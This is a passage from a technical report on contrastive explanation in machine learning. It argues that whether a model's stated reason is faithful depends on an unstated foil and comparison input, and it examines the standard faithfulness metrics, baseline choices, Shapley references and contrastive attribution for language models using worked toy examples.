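- in some hypothetical situation that the equations allow, the other values are at least part of a cause of Q;
- the two sets of values have nothing in common;
- no further variable could join the pair without breaking one of these conditions.

He applied this to his arthropod classifier, which answers "unknown" for any creature that doesn't match its table exactly. Bees have six legs, a stinger and four wings. Flies have six legs, no stinger and two wings. If a picture of a bee had shown five legs, the classifier would not have answered "bee", so having six legs is a cause of that answer. The stinger and the four wings can be part of the explanation for "bee" rather than "fly", but the six legs can't, because the number of legs would have to be six in both halves of the pair.

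The definition also gives the expected results for the diagnosis model if we let pneumonia win ties. The model needs a rule for ties because pneumonia can tie with flu but never beat it. With this rule, the contrastive cause of flu rather than cold is fever as opposed to no fever, and the contrastive cause of flu rather than pneumonia is cough as opposed to no cough.

Miller gives a parallel definition for questions that compare two actual cases, such as why a model labeled one picture "bee" and another "fly". His definition allows the cases to come from different versions of a model, as when a user asks why an update changed the answer. It also allows them to have the same output, as when someone asks why the model labeled two very different pictures "bee".

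### The argument

The example shows that the accuracy of one reason, in one model, depends on the contrast. The general argument has four premises:

1. An explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate, and unfaithful if it isn't.
2. To give F as the reason for an output is to claim that F made a difference to that output.
3. F makes a difference only relative to an alternative output and an alternative to F.
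4. Explanations rarely name these alternatives.

Whether an explanation is faithful can therefore depend on alternatives it does not name, but the premises do not show that it always does. Citing a reason the model never uses, such as the patient's name, is inaccurate for every foil and comparison input. If a model has only two possible outputs, there is only one possible foil, though one still has to choose the comparison input.

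### What an explanation claims

The first premise fits the causal definition of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg settled on. It also fits Shanklin and colleagues' view that a test has to start from the explanation's claims.

However, someone has to decide what claim a heatmap or a highlighted phrase represents, because neither is a statement. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims that a reader might take from a highlight, including that the marked text supports the decision, that it is sufficient for the decision, and that it includes all the information behind the decision. Some of these claims can be true of a highlight while others are false. One therefore has to specify both the claim and the contrast, because choosing one doesn't determine the other.

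The model performs the same calculation whatever question we ask about it, so an account that states the three formulas is accurate for everyone. Someone might object that the same should hold for any accurate account of the calculation. But "because of the fever" doesn't state the three formulas. It might be read as a claim about one of them, that the fever added 3 to the logit for flu, which is true whatever the foil is.

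However, adding 3 to the logit for flu is not enough to make the fever a reason for the output. Suppose we change the model so that fever also adds 3 to the logit for cold, and then subtract 3 from the logit for cold in every patient. Our patient's logits are still 5, 3 and 3, and the formula for flu is the same as before. But removing the fever now lowers all three logits by 3, which leaves every probability unchanged. The fever added 3 to the logit for flu in both models, but it influenced the choice of "flu" only in the original. Its influence depends on how much it added to flu compared with the other diagnoses. We need a foil to make that comparison, even though the foil changes nothing inside the model.

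### Reasons that make no difference on their own

Some tests of self-explanations already treat a stated reason as a claim about what would change the model's output. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), the model states an edit, and the experimenter makes that edit and checks whether the choice changes.

The trouble is that a result can have two reasons, either of which would be enough on its own. Miller extended his classifier with a second step that compares its answer with a label that a person may have attached to the picture. A picture fails only if the classifier and the label name different creatures, so it passes if either is "unknown". An unlabelled picture of a spider with seven legs, which the classifier can't identify, therefore passes. If we restore the missing leg, it still passes, because there is no label to disagree with. If we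 add a label and leave the leg missing, it still passes, because the classifier has given no answer. It fails only if we do both and the label names some other creature. The missing leg and the missing label both seem relevant to the result, but changing either one alone doesn't change it. On the definition Miller adopts, the cause is the two together.

Jacovi and Goldberg found something similar in a real classifier, a version of the language model BERT that they had trained to sort news stories. They had designed a procedure to explain why the model chose one class rather than another:

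1. The user names a foil and marks the words that seem to support it.
2. The model runs on those words alone.
3. If it now answers with the foil, a search finds the smallest addition to the marked words that brings back the original answer. The added words are what tipped the decision.

If the model doesn't answer with the foil in step 2, the user learns that the model does not treat those words as evidence for the foil. In one story, a software flaw in Siemens phones threatened the company's earnings. The right class was "business", but the model answered "science and technology". Without the headline, it would have answered "business". Adding back any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to bring back the wrong answer. So each of these words makes the difference if we start from the story without its headline. If we start from the full text and delete only "Siemens",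 the answer will presumably stay wrong, because the other two words remain.

The premise holds in such cases only if "made a difference" includes helping to make a difference, from some starting point. This weakens the premise but makes the comparison input more important, because whether "Siemens" made a difference depends on what else is in the text when we add or remove it.

The procedure also works for the diagnosis model, if pneumonia again wins ties. Given only cough and runny nose, the model outputs "cold", and adding fever changes the output back to "flu". Given only fever and runny nose, it outputs "pneumonia", and adding cough changes the output back to "flu".

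### Would a complete explanation need a foil?

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer holds that causation itself always involves two contrasts. Weber and De Bal quote the formula "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also describes views that put a contrast on the cause only, or on the effect only. Whichever view of causation is right, difference-making in a classifier needs both contrasts. The effect of the fever is the difference between the margins for two inputs, and each margin is the difference between the logits for two outputs, so calculating the effect requires choosing both pairs.

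But perhaps we need a foil only because our explanations are so short. A complete explanation might show why the model answered "flu" without a foil. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, considers this idea with the example of someone who asks why there is a green flame here and rejects every contrast, such as why the flame is green rather than some other colour, or why there is a flame rather than just air. Gijsbers thinks the request makes sense, but that the person must then be asking about every way in which there might have failed to be a green flame. On his view, a full explanation contains all the contrastive ones as fragments.

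Gijsbers also argues that nobody ever gives a full explanation of a real event. Suppose I see a colleague fall past my third-floor window, and someone explains that he was passing the fifth floor a second earlier and nothing stopped him. Those causes are sufficient for his passing my window, but I am as puzzled as before. Even the narrower question of why he is falling rather than safely inside has endlessly many answers, including that there are no angels who might have caught him. Gijsbers leaves open whether we could completely answer a question that specified a contrast for both the cause and the effect.

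For the diagnosis model, we can state a contrast completely. Having a fever rather than no fever moved the margin of flu over cold from −1 to 2. We can also write out the full explanation, since there are only two foils and seven other combinations of symptoms to compare the patient with. It would cover pneumonia because it would have a separate entry for pneumonia. Someone who says only "because of the fever" is giving one of these entries without specifying which one.

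A large model also differs from a falling colleague in that its developers can record every step of the calculation, but they could not learn what they want to know from the record alone. Lipton imagined that his car was belching black smoke and that God gave him a complete deduction of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the car. The deduction might not help him repair the car, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally. He would need to know why the car was smoking rather than running normally.

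The foil can also be everything except the fact, so that the question becomes why the model answered "flu" rather than anything else. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the "complete" explanation and report a common view among social scientists that it is usually too demanding, so people settle on a narrower foil suggested by the context. In the diagnosis model, "not flu" combines cold and pneumonia. Removing the fever changes the odds of flu against the other two from about 3.7 to 1 in its favour to about 2.9 to 1 against it. This effect is real, but it comes entirely from the comparison with cold, and a doctor told only about "not flu" could not tell that the fever did nothing to separate flu from pneumonia.

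### Omission or falsehood

*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) observes that explanations rarely mention the foil. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty", which is a good explanation if the alternative was drinking nothing but a bad one if it was tea. For tea, they suggest "because he hates tea", which works only for that foil. Neither sentence names its foil. Experiments in *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) indicate that people usually work out the foil from what the questioner seems to have expected.

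Leaving the contrast unstated also makes it easy to confuse a foil with a comparison input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation has a foil, including those from LIME, which alters an input in many ways and fits a simple model to the results. They say the altered inputs define the foil. In this report's terms, the altered inputs are comparison inputs, and the foil would be another output.

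If the foil is usually unstated, is an explanation that suits the wrong foil false? One might say that the doctor who had pneumonia in mind heard something true but incomplete. Philosophers have been cautious about this. *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), a book chapter with the same main title as Miller's paper, notes that many authors think the contrast affects "the truth, or at least the felicity" of an explanation. It suggests that if Adam would have eaten the first thing Eve handed him, we might reject "because he was hungry" as false, and not just as a poor answer, when the fact to be explained is that he ate the apple and the foil is the pear.

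When the explanation includes the foil, it seems right to call it false for models too. "The model chose flu rather than pneumonia because of the fever" asserts a difference that the arithmetic shows does not exist. The case is less clear if only the doctor has the foil in mind. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, we could call the answer faithful, because it contains accurate causal information, but not "human-aligned", because the doctor takes it to convey something else. I see no need to choose between the two descriptions, because under either one we have to know the foil before we can say whether the answer will give the doctor a true belief about the model.

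Good contrastive explanations leave out a great deal, so the objection is wrong to treat omission as the fault. Miller points out that someone who knows only how many wings the creature has can explain why the classifier answered "bee" rather than "fly", without knowing the full cause of "bee". Similarly, in an example of Lipton's that Gijsbers discusses, a preference for contemporary plays explains why Lipton went to see *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, though it may not explain why he went out at all.

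Adding the missing causes does not fix the explanation, so the fault is not omission. A doctor who is told "because of the fever and the cough" has heard every symptom that counted towards flu, but she will still believe that the fever helped to separate flu from pneumonia. To correct that belief, someone has to tell her that the fever put flu ahead of cold and the cough put it ahead of pneumonia.

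## Tests that remove parts of the input, and the contrasts they assume

To check "because of the fever", we removed the fever and ran the diagnosis model again. Most standard faithfulness metrics for attributions and rationales use the same test on real models. If an explanation picks out the right parts of the input, removing them should change the output a lot, and keeping only them should change it little. In the diagnosis example, we measured the margin over a named foil. The metrics instead use a single score for the fact, usually its probability or logit, and their formulas include no foil.

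### Five metrics

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made of seven text data sets, proposed two metrics for rationales. P is the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and R is the rationale:

comprehensiveness = probability of P on x − probability of P on x with R deleted

sufficiency = probability of P on x − probability of P on R alone

A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting it removes the words the model relied on. It should also have low sufficiency, which, confusingly, means that the rationale alone is almost enough to support the model's prediction. To score an attribution, DeYoung and colleagues treat its top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn as the rationale, and average the results.

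They call the text with R deleted a "contrast example", but this contrast is between inputs. In four of the seven data sets, the foil doesn't need to be stated because the model has only two possible outputs, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. The other three allow more than two outputs. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model answers a multiple-choice question with "Forest". Comprehensiveness measures how much probability "Forest" loses when the rationale is removed, but not which other answers gain it.

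For images, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a pair of metrics that work through all the pixels in order of importance, as given by the attribution. For a picture with d pixels:

deletion = average, for i from 1 to d, of the probability of P on x with the i most important pixels replaced

insertion = average, for i from 1 to d, of the probability of P on a blurred x with the i most important pixels restored

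A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good. Petsiuk and colleagues begin with a photograph of sheep in which a model detects a cow, and ask whether all the sheep are equally sheep-like to the model. The obvious foil for "cow" is "sheep", but the metrics track only one class at a time.

The removed pixels must be replaced with something, which papers usually call the baseline. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour rather than blurring, because a good classifier can infer what a small blurred patch contained. For insertion, they start from a blurred copy of the image, because the model might classify an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. They add that starting from a blurred copy gives every method a higher score.

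Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, point out that restoring the k most important pixels is the same as removing all the others. Insertion would therefore amount to deletion in the reverse order if both tests used the same filling, but they still use different ones. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still follow Petsiuk and colleagues' choices as the standard. They also train a network to produce attributions that score well on such curves, so the contrasts built into the metric now shape the explanations too.

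The fifth metric, infidelity, comes from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*. It checks whether an attribution predicts how the model's score s responds to changes in the input:

infidelity = average, over changes I, of (I · φ − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²

I is the amount the tester subtracts from each feature, and φ is the attribution. I · φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the predicted fall in the score. The rest of the formula measures how far this prediction is from the actual fall, so a lower value is better.

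Yeh and colleagues let the tester choose how to change the input, and prove that the best attribution depends on that choice. If the tester makes tiny changes to one feature at a time, the best attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. If the tester sets one feature at a time to zero, the best attribution is essentially the drop in score that each removal causes. If the tester removes random groups of features, with suitable weights, the best attribution is the set of Shapley values, another way of dividing the score among the features.

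### The foil inside a probability

The probability of P depends on its margins over all the other outputs:

probability of P = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of exp(−margin of P over Q), for every other output Q)

When this probability falls, at least one margin has shrunk, but the fall doesn't tell us which. For small changes to the input, we can work out how much each foil counts. The logarithm of the probability is the logit of P minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over all outputs. Its gradient is

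gradient of log-probability of P
= gradient of logit of P − sum of (probability of k × gradient of logit of k), over all outputs k
= sum of (probability of k × gradient of the margin of P over k), over all outputs k

The last step works because the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of the log-probability is therefore an average of the margins' gradients, weighted by the model's probabilities. (P's margin over itself is always zero, so it contributes nothing.) *ECSEL* (2026), which describes a classifier built from explicit equations, derives the same relation in another form: a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all classes.

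So a metric that follows the probability of flu has a mixture of the other diagnoses as its foil. Nobody chose this mixture, and it changes during the test. For the patient with all three symptoms, cold and pneumonia each have a probability of 0.107, so they count equally. If the tester removes the fever, cold has 95% of the probability not assigned to flu. If the tester removes the cough instead, pneumonia has 88% of it.

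The probability of flu starts at 0.787. Removing the fever lowers it to 0.26, which gives "fever" a comprehensiveness of 0.53. Removing the cough lowers it to 0.47, so "cough" gets only 0.32. Fever also has the better sufficiency, at 0.30 against 0.32. It should come first according to deletion and, by a hair, insertion as well. Yet only the cough separates flu from pneumonia. If we calculate deletion from a margin instead of the probability, the better order depends on the foil:

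| Order of removal | Deletion, probability of flu | Deletion, flu minus cold | Deletion, flu minus pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, cough, runny nose | 0.27 | −0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cough, fever, runny nose | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0 |

Lower is better, so we reach the same verdict using the probability as using the margin over cold, and the opposite verdict using the margin over pneumonia. Infidelity also depends on the contrast. An attribution of 3 to fever, 0 to cough and −1 to runny nose predicts the margin over cold perfectly, so its infidelity is 0. For the margin over pneumonia, the same attribution has an infidelity of 4.7 under the same one-symptom removals.

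*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats the common advice to use several metrics, and asks researchers to report where the metrics disagree, because Tomsett and colleagues found that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly. Gevaert and colleagues extended that finding to more metrics and eight image data sets. The advice is sensible, but it would not have helped the doctor who was wondering about pneumonia. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and insertion all agree about the fever because they are all calculated from the same probability.

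### Scores with no foil at all

Many evaluations, including those of Gevaert and colleagues, use the logit of P instead of its probability. But as we saw, a symptom can raise the logit for flu without influencing whether the model chooses flu. If we add 4 × runny nose to all three logits in the diagnosis model, no probability changes, but a metric based on the logit for flu would now rank the runny nose above the fever.

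The difference also occurs in real networks. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment in which Wang and Wang changed the pixels of photographs very slightly in the directions given by various gradients, then ran nine image classifiers on the changed photographs. Following the gradient of the correct class's logit raised that logit, but raising the class's probability and the classifiers' accuracy required subtracting the gradients of rival classes, either all of them weighted by probability or only the strongest rival's. Subtracting all the rivals' gradients with equal weight had much the same effect as using the logit's gradient alone, presumably because nearly all of the thousand classes were never likely predictions.

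Some tests of language models instead track every output at once. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measures the distance between the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens before and after a change to the prompt. The comparison uses neither a fact nor a foil. A change that only moves probability between rejected tokens still adds to the distance, although it has no bearing on why the model chose the token it did.

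The five metrics therefore make the following assumptions in their usual forms:

| Metric | Comparison inputs | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The text without the rationale | All other classes, weighted by probability |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | All other classes, weighted by probability |
| Deletion | The picture with growing areas of constant colour | The same mixture, or none if the score is a logit |
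| Insertion | A blurred picture with growing sharp areas | The same mixture, or none if the score is a logit |
| Infidelity | Whatever changes the tester specifies | Depends on the score |

### Three choices in every metric

Metrics can also disagree when there is only one possible foil. Shanklin and colleagues trace these disagreements to three choices they find in every metric: the comparisons, the assessment (what counts as a response in the explanation's favour) and the aggregation, which is usually an average. Comprehensiveness uses one comparison input, and its assessment is the drop in the score. Infidelity uses many, and its assessment is the squared error of the prediction, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. They reconstruct eight metrics from these choices, and each reconstruction ranks any two explanations exactly as the original metric does.

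They sort the eight metrics into three groups. Infidelity and a related correlation measure test whether the attribution's numbers match changes in the score. Comprehensiveness and two similar metrics test whether disturbing the named features changes the score. Sufficiency, insertion and one further metric test whether the named features can support the score by themselves, or whether the score stays the same when the other features change. In the last two groups, the comparison inputs depend on the explanation, so testers comparing two rationales run the model on a different text for each.

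Their proof that metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders uses a model with four features, each either on or off. With all four on, the score is 20. They compare three attributions and, for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, take the two highest-scoring features as the rationale:

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
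|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. Switching off feature 1 alone cuts the score from 20 to 8, so an attribution that matches the effects of single removals must give it 12. But features 1 and 2 without the others score only 1, so they are a very poor rationale by the standard of sufficiency. The metrics differ only in which features are switched off together and what the explanation claims about them. All three use the same "off" value, and the score divided by 20 could be a probability in a model with two classes, which leaves only one possible foil.

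Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because people share a concept of faithfulness that leaves some choices open. They also consider two other interpretations, that people might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness, or that the metrics might be imperfect instruments for measuring the same quantity. All eight metrics evaluate an explanation by how the model scores the actual input and the comparison inputs, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they define different quantities. The four-feature example supports this reading, because every number in it is exact and the metrics still disagree.

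They fix the score first and keep the predicted class the same for every comparison input, so the foil is not among their three choices. Their definition of disagreement also requires both metrics to use the same score. If comprehensiveness ranks "fever" and "cough" differently for the two margins, that does not count as a disagreement between metrics, because it is one metric applied to two scores. If faithfulness is incompletely specified, the score, including its foil, is a fourth unspecified choice.

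### Rankings that change with the baseline

Researchers have studied comparison inputs far more than foils. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on the image classifier ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs and varying only the baseline. Across their experiments they used eleven baselines, including black, the average colour of the data set, random noise and the picture's own pixels in shuffled order. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could pick a baseline to favour a particular method.

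Insertion gave a steadier ranking on ResNet50, but less so on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier. Another group had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a stable measure. When Picard and colleagues tried this with a wider range of baselines, the rankings still changed.

They then showed that the problem occurs even in a linear model, so it does not come from the complexity of deep networks. A linear model's score is a constant plus the sum of each feature's value times a fixed weight. If the baseline is zero, attributions that rank features by weight times value get the best deletion score. Several popular methods do this for a linear model, including Integrated Gradients and RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with their metrics. Picard and colleagues state that if the tester instead adds random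 noise to the features, the best attributions rank features by weight alone, as the plain gradient does.

(The second result needs a correction. Their noise is never negative, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the score. The order that minimizes deletion is then the reverse of the one they give, and their order would be right if the tester subtracted the noise. In both versions the feature values drop out, so their conclusion that the best order depends on the baseline still holds.)

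Suppose the score is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 6. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 6, so b matters more. But if we lower each by the same small amount, a matters three times as much as b.

### Unnatural inputs

A photograph with parts blacked out is unlike the photographs the model was trained on, so the model may be responding to the black patches rather than to the missing content. Researchers call such inputs "out of distribution". Deleting words from text causes the same problem, because it leaves fragments that nobody would write.

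One precaution is to keep the altered picture close to the original. Gevaert and colleagues replace at most 15% of the pixels when calculating deletion. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, trust deletion more than insertion because deletion starts from the real picture, while their version of insertion starts from a black one. Picard and colleagues checked this by measuring how far each altered picture was from the nearest training picture, as represented inside the network. About 80% of the insertion score came from unnatural pictures, while about 80% of the deletion score came from fairly natural ones. They think this is why insertion gives steadier rankings, since a method does well if it quickly makes the picture look normal again, whatever the baseline was.

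Testers can also fill the hole with something realistic, but this may not remove the information. Picard and colleagues discuss a classifier that recognizes huskies by the snow behind them. If a tester removes the snow and a generative model repaints the area to match the rest of the picture, it will paint more snow, so the score will hardly change and the snow will appear not to matter. Even plain removal can leave information behind. Yeh and colleagues note that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels show what was there, so they delete whole squares.

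Picard and colleagues found this trade-off across the existing baselines. Those that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the logits, also produced less natural pictures. They made a new baseline by searching for a picture that produces zero activity in the layer just before the output. It gave a better compromise, but it has to be made separately for each model, and the pictures differed greatly across the nine models they tried.

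A third approach is to retrain the model on pictures with holes, so that holes become normal. Gevaert and colleagues object that the retrained model can learn to use other parts of the picture, or even the shape of the holes. The test then measures which parts of the data are informative, not which parts the original model relied on.

For language models, Zhao and Shan proposed deleting tokens at random, with probabilities taken from the attribution, instead of deleting all the top tokens. Huang and Chan found that this favours attributions with high average scores, because the sufficiency test then keeps more of the prompt. They corrected for this by making every method keep the same expected share of tokens. With this correction, their own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness on two language models, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

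### Measurement error or different questions?

Picard and colleagues want a reliable baseline, which suggests that they see much of the disagreement as measurement error. On this view, there is a fact about which pixels matter, and a poor baseline distorts the measurement of it. They have good evidence that some baselines cause this distortion. When they gave a ResNet50 images containing only the baseline, it confidently assigned classes to several of them. Replacing part of an image with such a baseline therefore adds evidence for some class as well as removing the original pixels.

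But measurement error cannot explain the linear example, because we know the formula 3a + b completely and no input is unnatural. Feature b contributes more to the score when compared with zero, and a has more influence when each changes by the same small amount. More accurate measurement would confirm both results. We use the two baselines to answer different questions: why the score differs from what it would be without the feature, and why it differs from what it would be if the feature were slightly different.

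A baseline can be inaccurate only relative to the alternative input it is meant to represent. A grey square over a dog's head in a photograph is a poor substitute for the photograph without the head, but it exactly represents the photograph with the head covered by a grey square. Testers therefore have to say which alternative they mean before anyone can call a baseline inaccurate. They can then look for error by trying several fillings that are all meant to represent the missing head and checking whether the results converge. Shanklin and colleagues describe convergence as a test for disagreements that come from measurement, but they leave open whether the choice of baseline belongs with those or with the choices that define what to measure. It seems to belong with both, because results can differ through error in representing the same alternative or because testers are asking about different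 alternatives.

The eleven baselines that Picard and colleagues tried include both kinds of difference. Black and average grey are both attempts to show nothing, while shuffling the pixels keeps the colours and destroys the shapes, which sets up a different contrast. So we can't tell from their rankings how much of the instability a better filling would remove. Their own baseline is reasonable for comparing a region with one that carries no information for the model, but wrong for a developer who wants to know whether the model would still identify a husky on grass.

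Even a perfect baseline would not determine which foil to use. In the diagnosis model, zero is the obvious value for a missing symptom, and a patient with two symptoms is realistic, but whether the fever or the cough matters more still depends on the foil.

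## Attribution methods that state their contrast

Removal tests score only the fact, so the foil stays unstated. Designers of explanation methods have been more explicit, but most state only half of the contrast. Some let the user choose the comparison input, and others ask for a foil.

### Shapley values and their reference

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as players and the model's score as the payoff. They start from a comparison input, which they usually call the reference, and change its features one by one to their values in the actual input. The effect of each change can depend on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. With two features, A and B, there are only two orders:

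Shapley value of A = ½ × (score with A changed − score of the reference) + ½ × (score with both changed − score with B changed)

The values of A and B add up to the difference in score between the actual input and the reference.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, use a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company. It gives a score of 1 to men who are good lifters and 0 to everyone else. Suppose the applicant is a man and a good lifter, and the reference is a woman who isn't a good lifter. If we change the sex first, the score stays at 0 until we change the lifting, which then gets credit for the whole increase. In the other order, sex gets the credit. Each feature's Shapley value is therefore ½. Other references give other values:

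| Reference | Value of being male | Value of lifting well |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Woman, good lifter | 1 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter | 0 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. But an auditor who saw only the comparison with a man who lifts poorly would not discover that the model rejects every woman.

Popular methods use many references and average the results. KernelSHAP draws its references from the data. In this example, 10% of applicants are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well, so being male gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lifting gets 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.45. IME gives all four kinds of applicant equal weight, so each feature gets 0.375. Merrick and Taly proved that several methods compute averages of this kind and differ only in how they weight the references.

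The original definition of SHAP, the best-known of these methods, fills in a missing feature with values typical of people who share the features already known. Merrick and Taly tried it on a model that considers only the applicant's sex. Because every good lifter in the data is a man, knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict the score, and SHAP gives sex and lifting ability 0.05 each. Merrick and Taly regard this as a fault. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an opposing view, that crediting a feature the model ignores is useful because it can reveal that one feature stands in for another. This may help an auditor find proxies, but it is wrong as an account of what led the model to its output, since changing someone's lifting ability never changes this model's score.

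### Choosing the reference to fit a question

Merrick and Taly proposed that the person asking for an explanation should choose the references deliberately. To explain why a grading program gave an essay a B+, for example, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with every essay submitted. They also examined a loan model that rejected a high-income borrower after predicting a 0.28 risk of default. When they compared the borrower's application with all applications, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the risk, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00. When they compared it with accepted applications only, the four values were 0.11, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The changes are small, but someone who saw only the first set would conclude that three of the features played no part.

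Averaging can also hide large effects. In a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 for a prediction of 210 rentals. Yet it had the largest effect in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Some of these effects were positive and others negative, so they mostly cancelled out. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the attributions, or grouping references that give similar explanations.

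Kumar and colleagues read standard Shapley values as answers to the question "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where f(x) is the model's output and E(f(x)) is its average output. They object that there may be no realistic input with the average output, in which case nobody who understands the situation would expect it. In the moving company example, the average score is 0.5, so KernelSHAP's values of 0.05 and 0.45 explain why this applicant got 1 rather than 0.5, a score the model never gives. Khalifa requires a foil to be something that a person could reasonably have expected, and 0.5 hardly meets that requirement.

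Choosing a better reference avoids this problem, but Kumar and colleagues point out that people still can't tell from the attribution what to do. Their example is a model with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2 and the average score is 0, so x has a Shapley value of 2. The person's score is already at its maximum, so raising x would lower it, but the person might infer from the Shapley value that raising x would help. The value correctly compares the person's score with the average but doesn't measure the effect of increasing x.

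Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, tried to make Shapley values more useful to people who want to reverse a decision. For each rejected applicant, they use as references the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. They also report whether those people have higher or lower values of each feature, so that the applicant knows which way to change it.

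To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated applicants who change only their one, two or more highest-ranked features, in the suggested direction, until the decision changes. A good explanation lets applicants succeed with small changes. On data about home loans, personal loans and wine, the new references won more often than they lost against three common choices: the whole training set, everyone with the opposite label and everyone with the opposite prediction. But part of the advantage may come from the directions. Ordinary Shapley values don't include any, so the researchers gave the other methods a single set of directions based on correlations in the training data.

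Choosing references by their output, such as accepted applications, specifies the foil only indirectly. This is enough when there are two possible outcomes, because the score for one determines the score for the other. Albini and colleagues say their results extend trivially to more classes, but with more classes the score being explained has to include the foil too. Suppose we ask why the diagnosis model chose flu rather than a cold for the patient with all three symptoms, and our reference is a patient with only a runny nose, whom the model diagnoses with a cold. The logit for flu rises from 0 to 5, and the Shapley values are 3 for fever and 2 for cough. But the cough also adds 2 to the logit for cold. If we explain the margin of flu over cold instead, fever still gets 3 and cough gets 0. Albini and colleagues' preference for similar references would happen to avoid crediting the cough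 here, because the most similar patient with a cold differs only in having no fever.

Recent methods for language models still tend to state the comparison input and leave out the foil. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces chosen words of the prompt with the token that normally marks the end of a text, keeps the model's response fixed, and divides the change in the response's score among the replaced words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the prompt with one in which a given token could have been anything in the vocabulary. Because these comparisons differ, the two methods may give the same word different scores without either being wrong. Both explain how likely the response was without comparing it with a rival response.

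### Naming the foil

A foil is especially useful for language models, because a choice among tens of thousands of tokens involves many distinctions at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Standard attributions usually assign the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why the model chose a verb ending in "-ing", but not why it chose "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

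Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods by replacing the score of the predicted word with its score minus the foil's. In one of them, they blank out a word of the input and measure how far this difference falls. If the score is a logit, the result is exactly the effect we calculated for fever and cough, with a blank as the comparison input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blanking out each word lowers the logits as follows:

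| Word blanked out | Fall in "barking" | Fall in "crying" | Fall in "walking" | Effect against "crying" | Effect against "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| stop | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

"From" ranks first if we look only at "barking", but its contribution cancels out when we compare "barking" with either foil. GPT-2's real attributions show the same pattern. "Dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking", which people don't usually want to stop.

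Blanking out every word in turn is slow, so the other two methods use the gradient. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. One method calculates

influence of a word = (gradient of [score of prediction − score of foil] with respect to the word's embedding) · embedding

One method takes the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding, which estimates how far the difference between the two options' scores would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. The other adds up the sizes of the gradient's entries, which shows how sensitive the choice is to a word but not which option the word favours.

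Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, had already introduced a foil for text classifiers. Such a classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, h, and calculates each logit by multiplying h by a list of weights, w, for that class. The margin is therefore

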